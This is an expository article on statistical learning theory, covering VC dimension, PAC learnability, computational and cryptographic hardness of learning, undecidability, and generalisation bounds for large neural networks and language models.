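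The number of adjustable parameters can be a poor guide to VC dimension. Sterkenburg cites the standard example of rules that label a number x by the sign of sin(αx). These rules have one parameter, α, but their VC dimension is infinite because, for any n, there is a set of n points that a wave of suitably high frequency can fit however the points are labelled.

Once a sample is larger than the VC dimension d, the number of labellings that the class can produce grows only like nᵈ, while the number of possible labellings doubles with each new input. Straight lines produce at most 92 of the 1,024 labellings of ten points. Vapnik and Chervonenkis used this by comparing the training sample with an imaginary second sample of the same size. If the training error of a rule is far from its risk, its error rates on the two samples will probably differ as well. This comparison involves only 2n inputs,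 so the largest number of labellings that the class can produce on 2n inputs, m(2n), can replace |H|. In the version that Zhao quotes, with probability at least 1 − δ every hypothesis in the class satisfies

R(h) − Rₙ(h) ≤ √( (8/n) · ln( 4m(2n)/δ ) )

The limit falls towards zero if the VC dimension is finite, because the logarithm then grows much more slowly than n. If the dimension is infinite, m(2n) is 2²ⁿ and the limit stays above 3 for any number of examples, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Convergence can be slow; for straight lines in the plane, the formula requires about three million examples to guarantee a gap of at most one percentage point with 99% confidence.

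### Which classes can be learned

A class is *PAC learnable* if some algorithm can, for every ε and δ, come within ε of the lowest risk in the class with probability at least 1 − δ, given a large enough sample. The sample size needed may depend on ε and δ but not on the distribution. For rules with two possible labels, a class is PAC learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite, a result Sterkenburg calls the fundamental theorem of statistical learning theory. The theorem also establishes that minimising the training error is enough to learn any such class that is learnable.

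The bound above shows that a finite VC dimension is sufficient. It is also necessary. Suppose the dimension is infinite, and take any sample size n. The class shatters some set of 2n inputs, and the distribution may be uniform over that set. The sample then covers at most half of the set, so Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's theorem applies. For some labelling, the expected risk is at least 1/4, even though the class includes a perfect rule, since it contains every labelling of the set.

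The theorem uses a definition of learning that requires one sample size to work for every distribution. Aaronson therefore goes too far in taking it to mean that, in some sense, a finite VC dimension is necessary and sufficient for scientific induction to be possible. The class of all possible labellings of the whole numbers has an infinite VC dimension, but someone who memorises labels will eventually do well under any fixed distribution, since the total probability of the numbers not yet seen shrinks towards zero. The infinite dimension means only that nobody can say in advance how many examples this will take. Sterkenburg points to a theory of "universal learning", which Bousquet and colleagues published in 2021, as a way to study guarantees that depend on the distribution.

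Zhao raises a different objection, to the claim by the philosopher Gilbert Harman and the engineer Sanjeev Kulkarni that the theorem answers a version of the problem of induction because it states when learning from examples is reliable. Zhao proves that no procedure can determine, for every class definable by a formula of arithmetic, whether its VC dimension is finite, so people cannot always check whether the condition for reliability holds. But Zhao grants that they usually can for a particular class. The result therefore counts more against a universal test for reliability than against using the theorem for lines or conjunctions.

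For a class of VC dimension d, the best possible algorithm needs a number of examples proportional to

(d + ln(1/δ)) / ε if some hypothesis fits perfectly, and

(d + ln(1/δ)) / ε² if none need fit.

*The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes* (Zou, 2026) gives both results for ordinary classes and extends the second to rules that leave some inputs undefined. The second formula has been known since Michel Talagrand's work in 1994. The first took longer because the usual analysis of an algorithm that returns any fitting hypothesis adds a logarithmic factor. Steve Hanneke was the first to remove that factor from the high-probability guarantee, and a majority vote among three fitting hypotheses is enough.

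*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies a case between the two, where the input fully determines the label but no rule in the class captures how. For example, a detailed medical scan may fully determine whether an abnormality is present. If any two rules in the class disagree on at most some fixed number of inputs, the number of examples needed grows roughly with 1/ε instead of 1/ε². The algorithm achieves this partly by memorising labels, which is safe when the same input always has the same label. Without a limit on disagreements, the number of examples needed grows with 1/ε².

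In August 2026, Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy, in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, covered the whole range with one formula. If R* is the lowest risk in the class, their algorithm returns a hypothesis that, with probability at least 1 − δ, satisfies

R(h) ≤ R* + C · [ √( R* · (d + ln(1/δ)) / n ) + (d + ln(1/δ)) / n ]

Apart from the constant C, no algorithm can improve on this bound for every class and distribution. When R* is zero, the square-root term disappears, leaving the faster rate. But the proof gives a constant of 700 million. For the conjunctions, with δ = 0.01, the formula guarantees a risk below 100% only after about 17 billion examples, even if one conjunction is perfect. The result establishes how the need for data grows, but the crude formula for finite classes is more useful for deciding how many mushrooms to collect.

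### Simple classes and simple hypotheses

These results seem to prove Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations. In 1987 Anselm Blumer and colleagues made this argument for short hypotheses. There are fewer than 2ᵏ⁺¹ descriptions of at most k binary digits, so the hypotheses with short descriptions form a small class, and a small class can be learned from few examples.

Sterkenburg accepts the calculation but not the conclusion that simple hypotheses are more likely to be right. He quotes Judea Pearl, who pointed out in 1978 that simplicity is only incidental, because any other set with the same number of hypotheses would give the same result. For example, one can pick half of the 1,048,576 inputs at random and reverse every conjunction's labels on that half. No one would call the resulting rules simple, but the new class still has 3.5 billion of them and a VC dimension of 20,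 and it needs the same 2,660 examples. Goodman's "grue" similarly reverses the labels of emeralds that no one examines before a certain date.

Sterkenburg argues that someone who wants a PAC guarantee has a reason to make their hypothesis class as simple as their knowledge allows. They have to express what they already know as a class with a finite VC dimension, and the lower the dimension, the stronger the guarantee. Unlike the proposal of Goldblum and colleagues, this argument does not depend on the world being simple. It also does not depend on the language used to describe the hypotheses, since the VC dimension depends only on how they label inputs.

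Prior knowledge sets a limit to this. The risk of the chosen hypothesis is the sum of two parts:

R(h) = R* + ( R(h) − R* )

The *approximation error*, R*, is the lowest risk in the class. The *estimation error* is the additional risk from choosing a hypothesis other than the best one in the class. PAC bounds control only the estimation error. A class with a single rule has a VC dimension of 0 and no estimation error, but its rule may be wrong half the time. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos objected that the theory gives no guidance on which small class to choose. Sterkenburg agrees and claims only that, among classes that fit what one knows, a simpler one is better.

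Vapnik's method of *structural risk minimisation* automates part of this choice. The user ranks several classes in advance, and the algorithm minimises the training error plus a penalty that grows with the complexity of the class. Suppose there are 10,000 examples, and the penalty is the gap that Hoeffding's inequality allows with 99% confidence. The penalty is then about 2.4 percentage points for conjunctions with at most two conditions and 3.7 points for all conjunctions, so the algorithm would accept a third condition only if it reduced the training error by more than about 1.2 points. The data help choose between the classes, but the user still has to supply the ranking, which is an assumption.

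### What the guarantee leaves open

A PAC guarantee limits the average error. If all inputs over the 20 features are equally common, a conjunction with a risk of 1% can be wrong on more than 10,000 of them, and the theorem does not identify any input outside the sample that the conjunction classifies correctly. If the correct labels are fixed, the conjunction must be right on any input that accounts for more than 1% of cases, because a mistake there would push the risk above 1%. But the learner doesn't know the distribution, and there may be no such input. The limit also doesn't reflect how harmful each mistake is, unless the loss function does.

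The average is taken only over the distribution that produced the examples. Aaronson considers this the most serious drawback of the basic theory. He writes that the theory describes a student who prepares for an exam by solving last year's problems, but not Einstein making predictions about phenomena unlike any yet observed. If the new cases come from a different distribution, the 10,000 inputs that made up 1% of the old cases could make up most of the new ones.

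The hypothesis class also limits the guarantee. In the agnostic case, the learner's error gets close to that of the best hypothesis in the class, so if that hypothesis is wrong 30% of the time, a successful learner will also be wrong about 30% of the time.

A numerical example illustrates Sterkenburg's caution that the confidence of 1 − δ applies to the procedure, not to each rule it finds. Suppose someone looks for conjunctions in 1,000 unrelated problems, with 2,660 examples for each, and every conjunction has a risk of at least 1% in every problem. In as many as ten of these problems, a conjunction might fit all the examples by luck. That is consistent with 99% confidence, but all ten conjunctions would be bad, and the samples would not show this. To conclude that a particular rule that fits its examples is probably good, one also needs some reason to think that good rules in the class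 are not too rare.

The guarantees can also be far too pessimistic, because they have to hold for the worst distribution. Sterkenburg cites experiments from as early as 1992 in which much smaller samples were enough, and for large neural networks the classical bounds are usually too loose to be useful. The guarantees also cover only the number of examples, not computing time. Find-S finds a fitting conjunction, if there is one, in a single pass through the data, but for other classes a sample can contain enough information to identify a good hypothesis even when no fast way to find it is known.

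## What can be learned in reasonable time

Rules made of three conjunctions joined by "or" are only slightly more complex than the single conjunctions that Find-S learns in one pass. There are about 7 × 10²⁷ such rules over 20 features. By the formula for finite classes, about 6,900 examples are enough when ε = δ = 0.01, but a computer testing a billion rules per second would need about 220 billion years to try them all.

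There may be a faster method than trying them all. Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² steps, so that method is efficient. Aaronson notes that the fastest known method for the reverse task, finding a number's prime factors, takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with the cube root of n.

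Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, explains that a polynomial number of examples is enough to learn the class of all Boolean circuits (networks of "and", "or" and "not" gates) of polynomial size. However, the method behind this result tries one circuit after another, which takes exponential time.

### One rule in two forms

Logicians call each conjunction in a rule of this kind a *term*, and the whole rule a three-term DNF (disjunctive normal form). An invented example for poisonous mushrooms is

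(bitter and red) or (slimy and striped) or (foul and ringed)

The same rule can take the form of an "and" of "or"s. Each line below contains one condition from each term, and together the lines cover every possible choice:

- (bitter or slimy or foul) and
- (bitter or slimy or ringed) and
- (bitter or striped or foul) and
- (bitter or striped or ringed) and
- (red or slimy or foul) and
- (red or slimy or ringed) and
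- (red or striped or foul) and
- (red or striped or ringed)

A mushroom that satisfies a whole term satisfies every line, because every line contains a condition from that term. A mushroom that fails all three terms fails at least one condition in each, so the line made of those three conditions is false. The second form is a 3-CNF (conjunctive normal form), an "and" of clauses with at most three conditions each. It can be much longer than the first, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. For example, three terms with five conditions each produce 125 clauses.

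Valiant's 1984 paper contains an efficient algorithm for learning 3-CNF formulas. Over 20 features there are 9,920 possible clauses with at most three conditions. The algorithm starts with a rule that requires every clause, then deletes any clause that a positive example violates. The first positive example removes 1,350. A clause that belongs to the true rule holds for every positive example, so the algorithm never deletes it. The final rule therefore rejects everything the true rule rejects, and it accepts every positive example in the sample because no remaining clause excludes one.

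Learning is *proper* if the hypothesis must come from the same class as the true rule, and *improper* if the learner may choose it from a larger class. Every three-term DNF has an equivalent 3-CNF, but many 3-CNF formulas have no equivalent three-term DNF, so a learner that outputs a 3-CNF formula learns three-term DNF improperly. The larger class requires more examples under the formula for finite classes, for example with ε = δ = 0.01.

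| | 20 features | 100 features |
|---|---|---|
| Three-term rules to search | 7 × 10²⁷ | 2 × 10¹⁴² |
| Examples for a three-term rule that fits | 6,900 | 33,000 |
| Clauses to check for a 3-CNF | 9,920 | 1.3 million |
| Examples for a 3-CNF that fits | 688,000 | 91 million |

With 100 features, the improper learner needs about 2,700 times as many examples, but its work is still feasible. Trying 10¹⁴² rules is not.

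### Why the short form is hard to find

Pitt and Valiant (1988), in *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples*, proved that, under a standard assumption, no efficient algorithm can properly learn even two-term rules. The proof for three terms, which Servedio sketches, turns a colouring puzzle into a learning problem. The puzzle is to colour the points of a network red, green or blue so that no line joins two points of the same colour.

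Each example has one yes-or-no feature per point. Each point provides a positive example, with "no" for that point and "yes" for all the others. Each line provides a negative example, with "no" for its two ends and "yes" for the rest.

If a colouring exists, a three-term rule fits all these examples. Its red term requires "yes" for every point that is not red, and the green and blue terms work the same way. A red point's example satisfies the red term. The two ends of a line have different colours, so for each colour, at least one end is not that colour. The line's example therefore violates all three terms.

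Conversely, a three-term rule that fits the examples gives a colouring if each point takes the colour of a term that accepts its example. Suppose two joined points had the same colour. One term would then accept both of their examples, so it could not require "yes" for either point, nor "no" for any point. It would therefore also accept the line's negative example, and the rule would not fit.

A proper learning algorithm could thus solve the puzzle. It would receive random draws from these examples, with ε set below one divided by the number of examples, so even one mistake would make a rule's risk too high. If some rule fits all the examples, the algorithm will probably find one.

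The argument doesn't apply to 3-CNF. Four points all joined to one another need four colours, so no three-term rule fits their ten examples. A 3-CNF fits them by requiring "yes" for at least one end of each line. This works for every network, whether or not three colours are enough, so finding such a formula doesn't help solve the colouring puzzle.

The colouring puzzle is *NP-complete*, which means that an efficient algorithm for it would provide one for every problem whose solutions a computer can check efficiently, such as Sudoku on boards of any size. Almost all complexity theorists believe that no such algorithm exists, even one that uses random choices, but nobody has proved it. Servedio explains that results of this kind need some unproved assumption because, if solutions that can be checked efficiently could always be found efficiently, an algorithm could quickly find a fitting hypothesis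 in any reasonable class.

Two-term rules remain hard to learn even if the learner's answer may have any fixed number of terms. *Hardness of Learning DNFs using Halfspaces* (2019) cites a proof of this and extends it to answers that combine a fixed number of linear rules.

A rule can therefore be hard to find in its readable form. A person can understand three terms, but hardly the thousands of clauses that an improper learner may return. Small decision trees are also easy to read, and they present a similar problem. *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (Kearns and Valiant, 1994) cites a 1989 result by Thomas Hancock that, under the same assumption as for DNF, no efficient algorithm can learn trees of a given size if it must return trees of that size.

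These theorems concern the worst case and how running time grows, so they don't rule out finding a good three-term rule for a particular file with 20 features. The distribution of inputs also matters. If all inputs are equally common, a term with 20 conditions applies to only about one input in a million, so a learner can ignore it. Servedio reports that much faster algorithms for learning DNF exist in that case.

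Wrong labels, however, make even conjunctions hard to learn. Suppose some conjunction labels 99% of the examples correctly. Servedio describes a 2009 result showing that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can reliably find a conjunction, or any other linear rule, that labels even 51% of them correctly. So although 136,000 examples are enough to identify a nearly optimal conjunction over 20 features, there is no general efficient way to find it.

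### Rules that are hard to learn in any form

The colouring argument does not settle whether a learner could succeed by giving its hypothesis in another form. Kearns and Valiant identified classes that cannot be learned in reasonable time using any form of hypothesis that a computer can evaluate efficiently, as long as certain ciphers are secure.

In public-key cryptography, Alice publishes a method for encrypting messages and keeps the decryption key secret. In a version of RSA that Servedio uses, she chooses two secret primes and publishes their product N. Bob encrypts a number by cubing it and taking the remainder after division by N. With the toy primes 5 and 11, N is 55, and the message 7 becomes 13, because 7³ = 343 = 6 × 55 + 13. Alice can calculate the secret exponent 27 from the two primes and recover the message, because 13²⁷ leaves a remainder of 7 after division by 55.

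An eavesdropper, Eve, knows N but not the primes, yet she can make as many labelled examples as she likes by choosing messages and encrypting them. The input is the encrypted message, and the label could be whether the original was odd or even, such as 13 with the label "odd". If an algorithm could learn this rule, Eve could use it on Bob's messages. Kearns and Valiant cite a proof that predicting this label even slightly better than by guessing is as hard as decrypting the whole message. If the cipher is secure, no efficient algorithm can predict the label even slightly better than by guessing.

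Eve has plenty of data. If N has 2,048 binary digits, there are at most 2²⁰⁴⁸ exponents to consider, and the formula for finite classes gives a sample size of about 142,000. An exponent that fits all of those examples would probably predict at least 99% of the labels correctly, but she has no efficient way to find one.

Decryption is a fairly complicated calculation, and Kearns and Valiant wanted to find the simplest rules that are hard to learn, so they added repeated squares of the encrypted message to the input. If the encrypted message is 13, the squares leave remainders of 4, 16, 36 and 31. Decryption then only requires multiplying some of the numbers in the input and taking the remainder: 13 × 4 × 36 × 31 leaves a remainder of 7. Eve could calculate the squares herself, so the longer input doesn't help her. The remaining calculation is simple enough for a Boolean formula of polynomial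 size. The result also covers finite automata, which read an input one symbol at a time with a fixed amount of memory, and shallow threshold circuits, which Kearns and Valiant describe as simplified neural networks.

Zhimin Zhao's *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) uses cryptographic functions to distinguish the rules a program can compute from the rules a learner can find. Someone with the key can decrypt a message easily, but someone without it cannot learn the key from any number of examples.

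These results depend on assumptions that may turn out to be false. Aaronson notes that a large quantum computer could factor numbers efficiently, which would break RSA. In 2014, Amit Daniely and two colleagues derived the hardness of several learning problems from a new assumption about random logical puzzles, which other researchers soon proved false. *Complexity theoretic limitations on learning DNF's* (2014), by Daniely and Shai Shalev-Shwartz, replaces it with a more standard assumption and shows that DNF rules are hard to learn once the number of terms grows faster than the logarithm of the number of features, even if the learner can express its answer in any form. Valiant's method still works for any fixed number of terms.

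These results make it very unlikely that one efficient algorithm can learn every rule that a small formula or network can express. They do not show that the rules people want to learn are hard to learn, since ordinary data, such as photographs of mushrooms, do not contain a secret key.

### A learning problem the axioms do not settle

The standard axioms of mathematics do not always settle whether a problem is learnable, even by a learner with unlimited computing time. Five mathematicians and computer scientists proved this for one problem in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2019. Their motivating example is a website owner who must choose the audience for an advertisement without knowing who will visit.

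In the abstract version, the visitors are numbers between 0 and 1, and an unknown distribution puts all its probability on finitely many of them. The learner receives a sample and must return a finite set of numbers whose total probability is at least 2/3. The sample size must be fixed in advance, even though the distribution may be spread over far more numbers than the sample contains.

The proof connects this task to a game. Alice receives a few numbers and sends Bob all but one of them, and Bob must return a finite set that contains all of Alice's numbers. With whole numbers, Alice can receive two and send the larger, and Bob returns every whole number from 0 up to it. This strategy fails for the numbers between 0 and 1, because infinitely many of them are smaller than any given one. The proof shows that the learning problem is solvable exactly if Alice and Bob can win for some fixed quantity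 of numbers.

Whether they can depends on how many numbers there are between 0 and 1. The *continuum hypothesis* states that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of all real numbers. If it is true, one can order the numbers between 0 and 1 so that the numbers before any given number can be listed as a first, a second and so on. Alice receives three numbers and sends the one that comes last in this order. The other two are on that number's list, and she also sends the one further down the list. Bob returns the last number and everything on its list down to and including the other number Alice sent. This set is finite and includes the third number. If there are instead infinitely many sizes of infinity between the whole numbers and the real numbers, no such strategy exists, however many numbers Alice receives. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that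 the axioms neither refute nor prove the continuum hypothesis, and both situations are consistent with the axioms.

This does not affect ordinary classification with two labels, where a class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. That theorem follows from the standard axioms. Showing that the dimension is at least d takes only d inputs and 2ᵈ hypotheses. The five researchers proved that no quantity that can be checked in this finite way determines learnability in their problem. Hart (2019), in *Machine learning and the Continuum Hypothesis*, suggests that even their problem may not be so undecidable. The researchers trace the difficulty to the definition of a learner as any mathematical function from samples to answers, whether or not a program could compute it. Bob's strategy relies on an ordering whose existence follows from the axioms, but they give no procedure for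 calculating it.

### Learners that have to be programs

In 2020, Sushant Agarwal and colleagues studied what changes if the learner must be an algorithm. They found that a finite VC dimension is no longer enough for proper learning. One can see why from Alan Turing's theorem that no program can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops.

Let the inputs be names such as "program 5" and "step 300". For each program that stops, the class contains one rule, which accepts only that program and the step at which it stops. This class has a VC dimension of 1. Suppose every example is "program 5" with the label yes. If program 5 stops, one rule in the class fits perfectly, and a proper learner that comes close to the lowest risk must return it. If program 5 never stops, every rule in the class rejects it. If such a learner were computable, we could therefore determine whether any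 program stops by checking whether the learner's rule accepts it, which contradicts Turing's theorem.

An improper learner, which may answer with a rule outside the class, can return a rule that accepts "program 5" without knowing whether the program stops. But Sterkenburg proved in 2022 that some classes with a finite VC dimension have no computable learner, even an improper one, although a program can recognise descriptions of their rules.

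### Search in practice

Practitioners mostly use *heuristic* search, which often works well but is not guaranteed to find the best hypothesis in the class. Training a neural network usually starts from random weights and repeatedly changes them slightly in a direction that reduces the training error. Kearns and Valiant note that results from 1988 imply that several kinds of network are hard to learn if the learner must output a network of the same kind.

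A hypothesis found by a heuristic can still have a guarantee. The bounds for finite classes and finite VC dimension cover every hypothesis in the class at once, so they apply whether an algorithm found its hypothesis by exhaustive search or by luck. But the bounds do not determine which of the fitting hypotheses the algorithm will return.

Suppose the sample contains a single positive example over 20 features. Valiant's deletion algorithm keeps every clause that the example satisfies, including 20 clauses with one condition each, so its rule accepts that input and no other. Another algorithm might start with no clauses and add one only when it has to reject a negative example, so its rule would accept all 1,048,576 inputs. Both rules are 3-CNF formulas with no training errors. If the true rule is a 3-CNF and there are enough examples, the two algorithms will probably agree on most new inputs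 from the same distribution, but they can still disagree on inputs that it rarely or never produces.

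## Why large neural networks generalise

The bounds for finite classes and finite VC dimension are informative only if the class is small compared with the sample. The class of functions a large neural network can compute is too large for this, yet such networks often classify new cases well, even when their training error is zero.

### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested how easily a large neural network can fit labels that contain no pattern. They used an image network with 1,649,402 adjustable weights and the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, which show ten kinds of thing, such as ships and frogs. They trained the network once on the real labels and once with every label replaced by a random one, using the same training settings.

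| Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 100% | 85.75% |
| Random | 100% | 9.78% |

No method can predict random labels better than chance, so the 9.78% is about what guessing among ten classes achieves. The perfect training accuracy was surprising, and reaching it took only a small constant factor longer than with the real labels. Networks also fitted images made of random pixels. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95.2% of the random labels. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the network still fitted every training image, and its test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

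A bound that depends only on the hypothesis class and the number of examples has the same value for both rows of the table. With random labels, test error exceeded training error by about 90 percentage points, so a valid bound for this class must be at least about that large. It is just as large for the real labels, where the gap was 14 points. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a simple network with 2n + d weights can produce any labelling of n inputs with d features each. For 50,000 images with 2,352 colour values each, that is 102,352 weights, about a sixteenth of the number in their network. Bounds based on uniform stability, which measures how much replacing one training example can change the result, also have the same value for real and random labels, because the standard definition does not depend on the labels.

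Practitioners often restrict a network during training, for example by penalising large weights. Adding such a penalty and randomly cropped copies of the images raised test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%. This gain is modest, so these restrictions are unlikely to be the main reason the network generalises. This does not contradict learning theory. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) points out that a small hypothesis class is necessary only for a guarantee that covers every distribution, and a network can do well on photographs without such a guarantee.

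Enlarging a network that already fits every training example can still reduce its test error. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues drew attention to a pattern called *double descent*. As the number of weights grows, test error first falls, then rises until the network is just large enough to fit all the training data, and then falls again. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) traces the observation back to 1989 and notes that it also occurs in linear models. Wilson argues that once many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly, training error no longer determines which one training finds. As the network grows, a larger share of these settings are "flat", meaning that small changes to the weights hardly affect the error, and flat settings tend to generalise better.

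### Counting only the networks that training finds

Gradient descent does not return every function in the class, and on real photographs it may return only well-behaved ones. But the classical approach can fail even if it counts only the functions that training produces, as Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) proved in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*. *Uniform convergence* means that risk and empirical risk are close for every hypothesis in a class at once, which the VC bound establishes.

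Their simplest example is a linear rule, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and chooses a label by the sign of the total. A few features indicate the label, and a far larger number contain random noise. After one pass of gradient descent, the weights combine the right pattern with the noise from all the training examples. For a training example, the informative features add 4 to the total in favour of the correct label, and the noise features add about 32 more because the weights contain that example's own noise. For a new example, the noise features add almost nothing because its noise is unrelated to the noise in the weights. The informative features still add 4, which is nearly always enough to give the correct label.

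If the sign of the noise is reversed in every training example and the labels are kept, the noise features contribute about −32, so the rule gets all of the altered examples wrong. The altered sample is exactly as probable as the original, because the noise is as likely to be positive as negative. A uniform convergence bound may ignore a small fraction of the possible samples, but it must hold for every pairing of a remaining sample with a rule learned from a remaining sample. Some of these pairings match a rule with the reversed version of the sample it was trained on. The rule's risk is close to zero but its error on that reversed sample is 100%, so the bound must be close to 1, even if the class contains only rules that predict well.

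Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a network with 100,000 hidden units. They trained it to tell which of two spheres in 1,000 dimensions a point was on, with one sphere slightly larger than the other. The network classified new points well, but when they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, it got all the moved points wrong.

They also evaluated published bounds for networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. At the rates they measured, training on ten times as many examples cut the test error by more than half but made the bounds nearly five times larger. This happened when the networks were trained on one example at a time, and the bounds behaved better with larger batches. The results also do not rule out that uniform convergence could work for networks trained with a penalty on large weights.

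### Bounds based on description length

The proof for finite classes divides the permitted failure probability δ equally among the hypotheses, but unequal shares work just as well. Before seeing the data, one chooses a prior π that gives each hypothesis a probability π(h), with a total of at most 1. Each hypothesis then receives the share δ · π(h). By the one-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality, a single hypothesis has a gap of ε or more with probability at most e^(−2ε²n), if the loss lies between 0 and 1. Setting this limit equal to δ · π(h) and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis satisfies

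R(h) − Rₙ(h) ≤ √( (ln(1/π(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

The length of a description provides one such prior. Suppose a code describes each hypothesis in a string of bits, and no description is the beginning of another. Giving a hypothesis with a K-bit description the probability 2⁻ᴷ keeps the total at or below 1, and the bound becomes

R(h) − Rₙ(h) ≤ √( (K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

This formula depends on how briefly one can describe the function that training found, not on how many other functions the network could have computed.

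A one-megabyte file holds a description of 8 million bits. With 50,000 examples, the formula limits the gap to 7.4, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. With a billion independent examples, the limit is about 0.05. Guaranteeing a gap of at most ten percentage points from 50,000 examples with 99% confidence would require a description of at most about 1,436 bits, or 180 bytes.

Unlike a VC bound, this formula can give different bounds for the network trained on real labels and the one trained on random labels. Listing 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes about 166,000 bits, and they can almost never be described in many fewer. A network that reproduces them all therefore needs a description at least about that long, which puts the bound above 1. More examples would not help, because the description would grow in proportion to their number. A network that fits the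 real labels may have a much shorter description.

*PAC-Bayes* bounds, which date from the late 1990s, extend the idea to a distribution Q over hypotheses, from which the user draws one at random. A common form, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every Q at once, is

E_Q[R(h)] ≤ E_Q[Rₙ(h)] + √( (KL(Q‖π) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) )

Here KL(Q‖π) is the average of ln(Q(h)/π(h)) over hypotheses drawn from Q. It is zero if Q equals the prior, and large if Q gives high probability to hypotheses that are improbable under the prior. If Q puts all its probability on a single hypothesis h, KL(Q‖π) is ln(1/π(h)), and the bound is almost the same as the one above. If many similar settings of the weights work about equally well, Q can be spread over all of them instead of specifying the weights precisely, which makes KL(Q‖π), and therefore the bound, smaller.

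Wilson describes the calculation as straightforward. One trains the network by any method, measures its training error and the size of the file that stores it, and puts both into the formula. The coding scheme for the file has to be fixed before anyone sees the data. He cites a 2022 result that a network with millions of weights has an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10, with at least 95% confidence.

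However, researchers get such figures by altering the training so that the network compresses well, and the bound applies to the altered network. In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, setting the noise weights to zero likewise produces a simple rule with a good bound. But they proved that no uniform convergence argument can extend this bound to the original rule, and that PAC-Bayes bounds for the original rule are nearly useless.

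### Bounds for language models

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, a word or part of a word, given the text before it. Its loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is measured in bits for logarithms to base 2 and in nats for natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The code-length bound does not apply directly, because neighbouring tokens are not independent and the loss has no upper limit.

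Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, solved the first problem by treating whole documents as independent draws, and the second by mixing a little random guessing into the model's predictions. A bound is *vacuous* if it guarantees nothing better than random guessing. To avoid a vacuous bound, they trained a version of GPT-2 by adjusting only a small set of numbers, which determined the changes to its 124 million weights.

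| | Compressed GPT-2 | Ordinary GPT-2 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound on loss, bits per token | 12.12 | 70.76 | 15.62 |
| Measured loss on new text, bits per token | 10.53 | 4.35 | 15.62 |
| Upper bound on share of tokens predicted wrongly | 96.41% | 100% | 99.99% |

The ordinary model performs much better, but its bound is vacuous. The compressed model's informative bound guarantees that it predicts at least 3.59% of tokens correctly, but the model often writes ungrammatical text. Versions with up to 849 million weights had slightly lower bounds on the loss, between 11.95 and 12.10 bits.

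In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, the same group (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) obtained bounds for models that write well. They proved a bound that counts every token as a data point, although each may depend on the text before it. They applied it to models as large as Meta's LLaMA2-70B, with 70 billion weights, after rounding each weight to between two and four bits. At two bits per weight, describing the model takes about 140 billion bits. Their dataset had 1.2 trillion tokens, so the square root in the formula is about 0.2. This is then multiplied by the range of possible losses. The resulting bounds on the loss are lower than the loss from guessing.

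The theorem bounds the average loss on next tokens drawn afresh for each context in the training text. This quantity is narrower than the risk because it leaves out contexts that are absent from the training text. Lotfi and colleagues reply that many different tokens can follow most contexts, so a model cannot get a good bound by memorisation alone. Across GPT-2 models of different sizes, an approximation of this average loss also closely tracked accuracy on other tasks.

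In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) tightened the bound on the generalisation gap and used it to study why larger models generalise better. They examined Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion weights, each after training on about 20 tokens per weight. At a fixed ratio of tokens to weights, the description length per token does not grow with the model. Two other terms in the bound shrink as models get larger: the variation in loss from one token to the next, and the loss added by rounding the weights. The bound on the gap is therefore smaller for larger models.

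Finzi and colleagues work through a typical case with three bits per weight, where the training loss is about 2 nats per token and the bound on the gap between training and test loss is about 1.8. Adding these gives a bound of about 3.8 nats on the test loss. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of 13.5%, and a loss of 3.8 nats to 2.2%, while guessing among 50,000 tokens gives it 0.002%. The bound is therefore far better than guessing but still very loose, because the gap in practice is tiny compared with the loss. It also applies to a rounded version of the model with some guessing mixed into its predictions, rather than to the original model.

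### How much the bounds explain

Wilson argues that the ability to fit noise, double descent and the success of networks with more weights than examples all result from combining a flexible hypothesis class with a preference for simple hypotheses. He finds them neither mysterious nor specific to neural networks. A polynomial of degree 150 behaves the same way if higher powers carry a larger penalty. It fits regular data with a simple curve, yet it can also fit pure noise perfectly. The preference need not come from gradient descent. In a 2022 experiment that Wilson cites, researchers tried random settings of the weights until one fitted the training data, and the resulting networks generalised about as well as networks trained in the usual way. He considers it an open question why larger networks are easier to compress.

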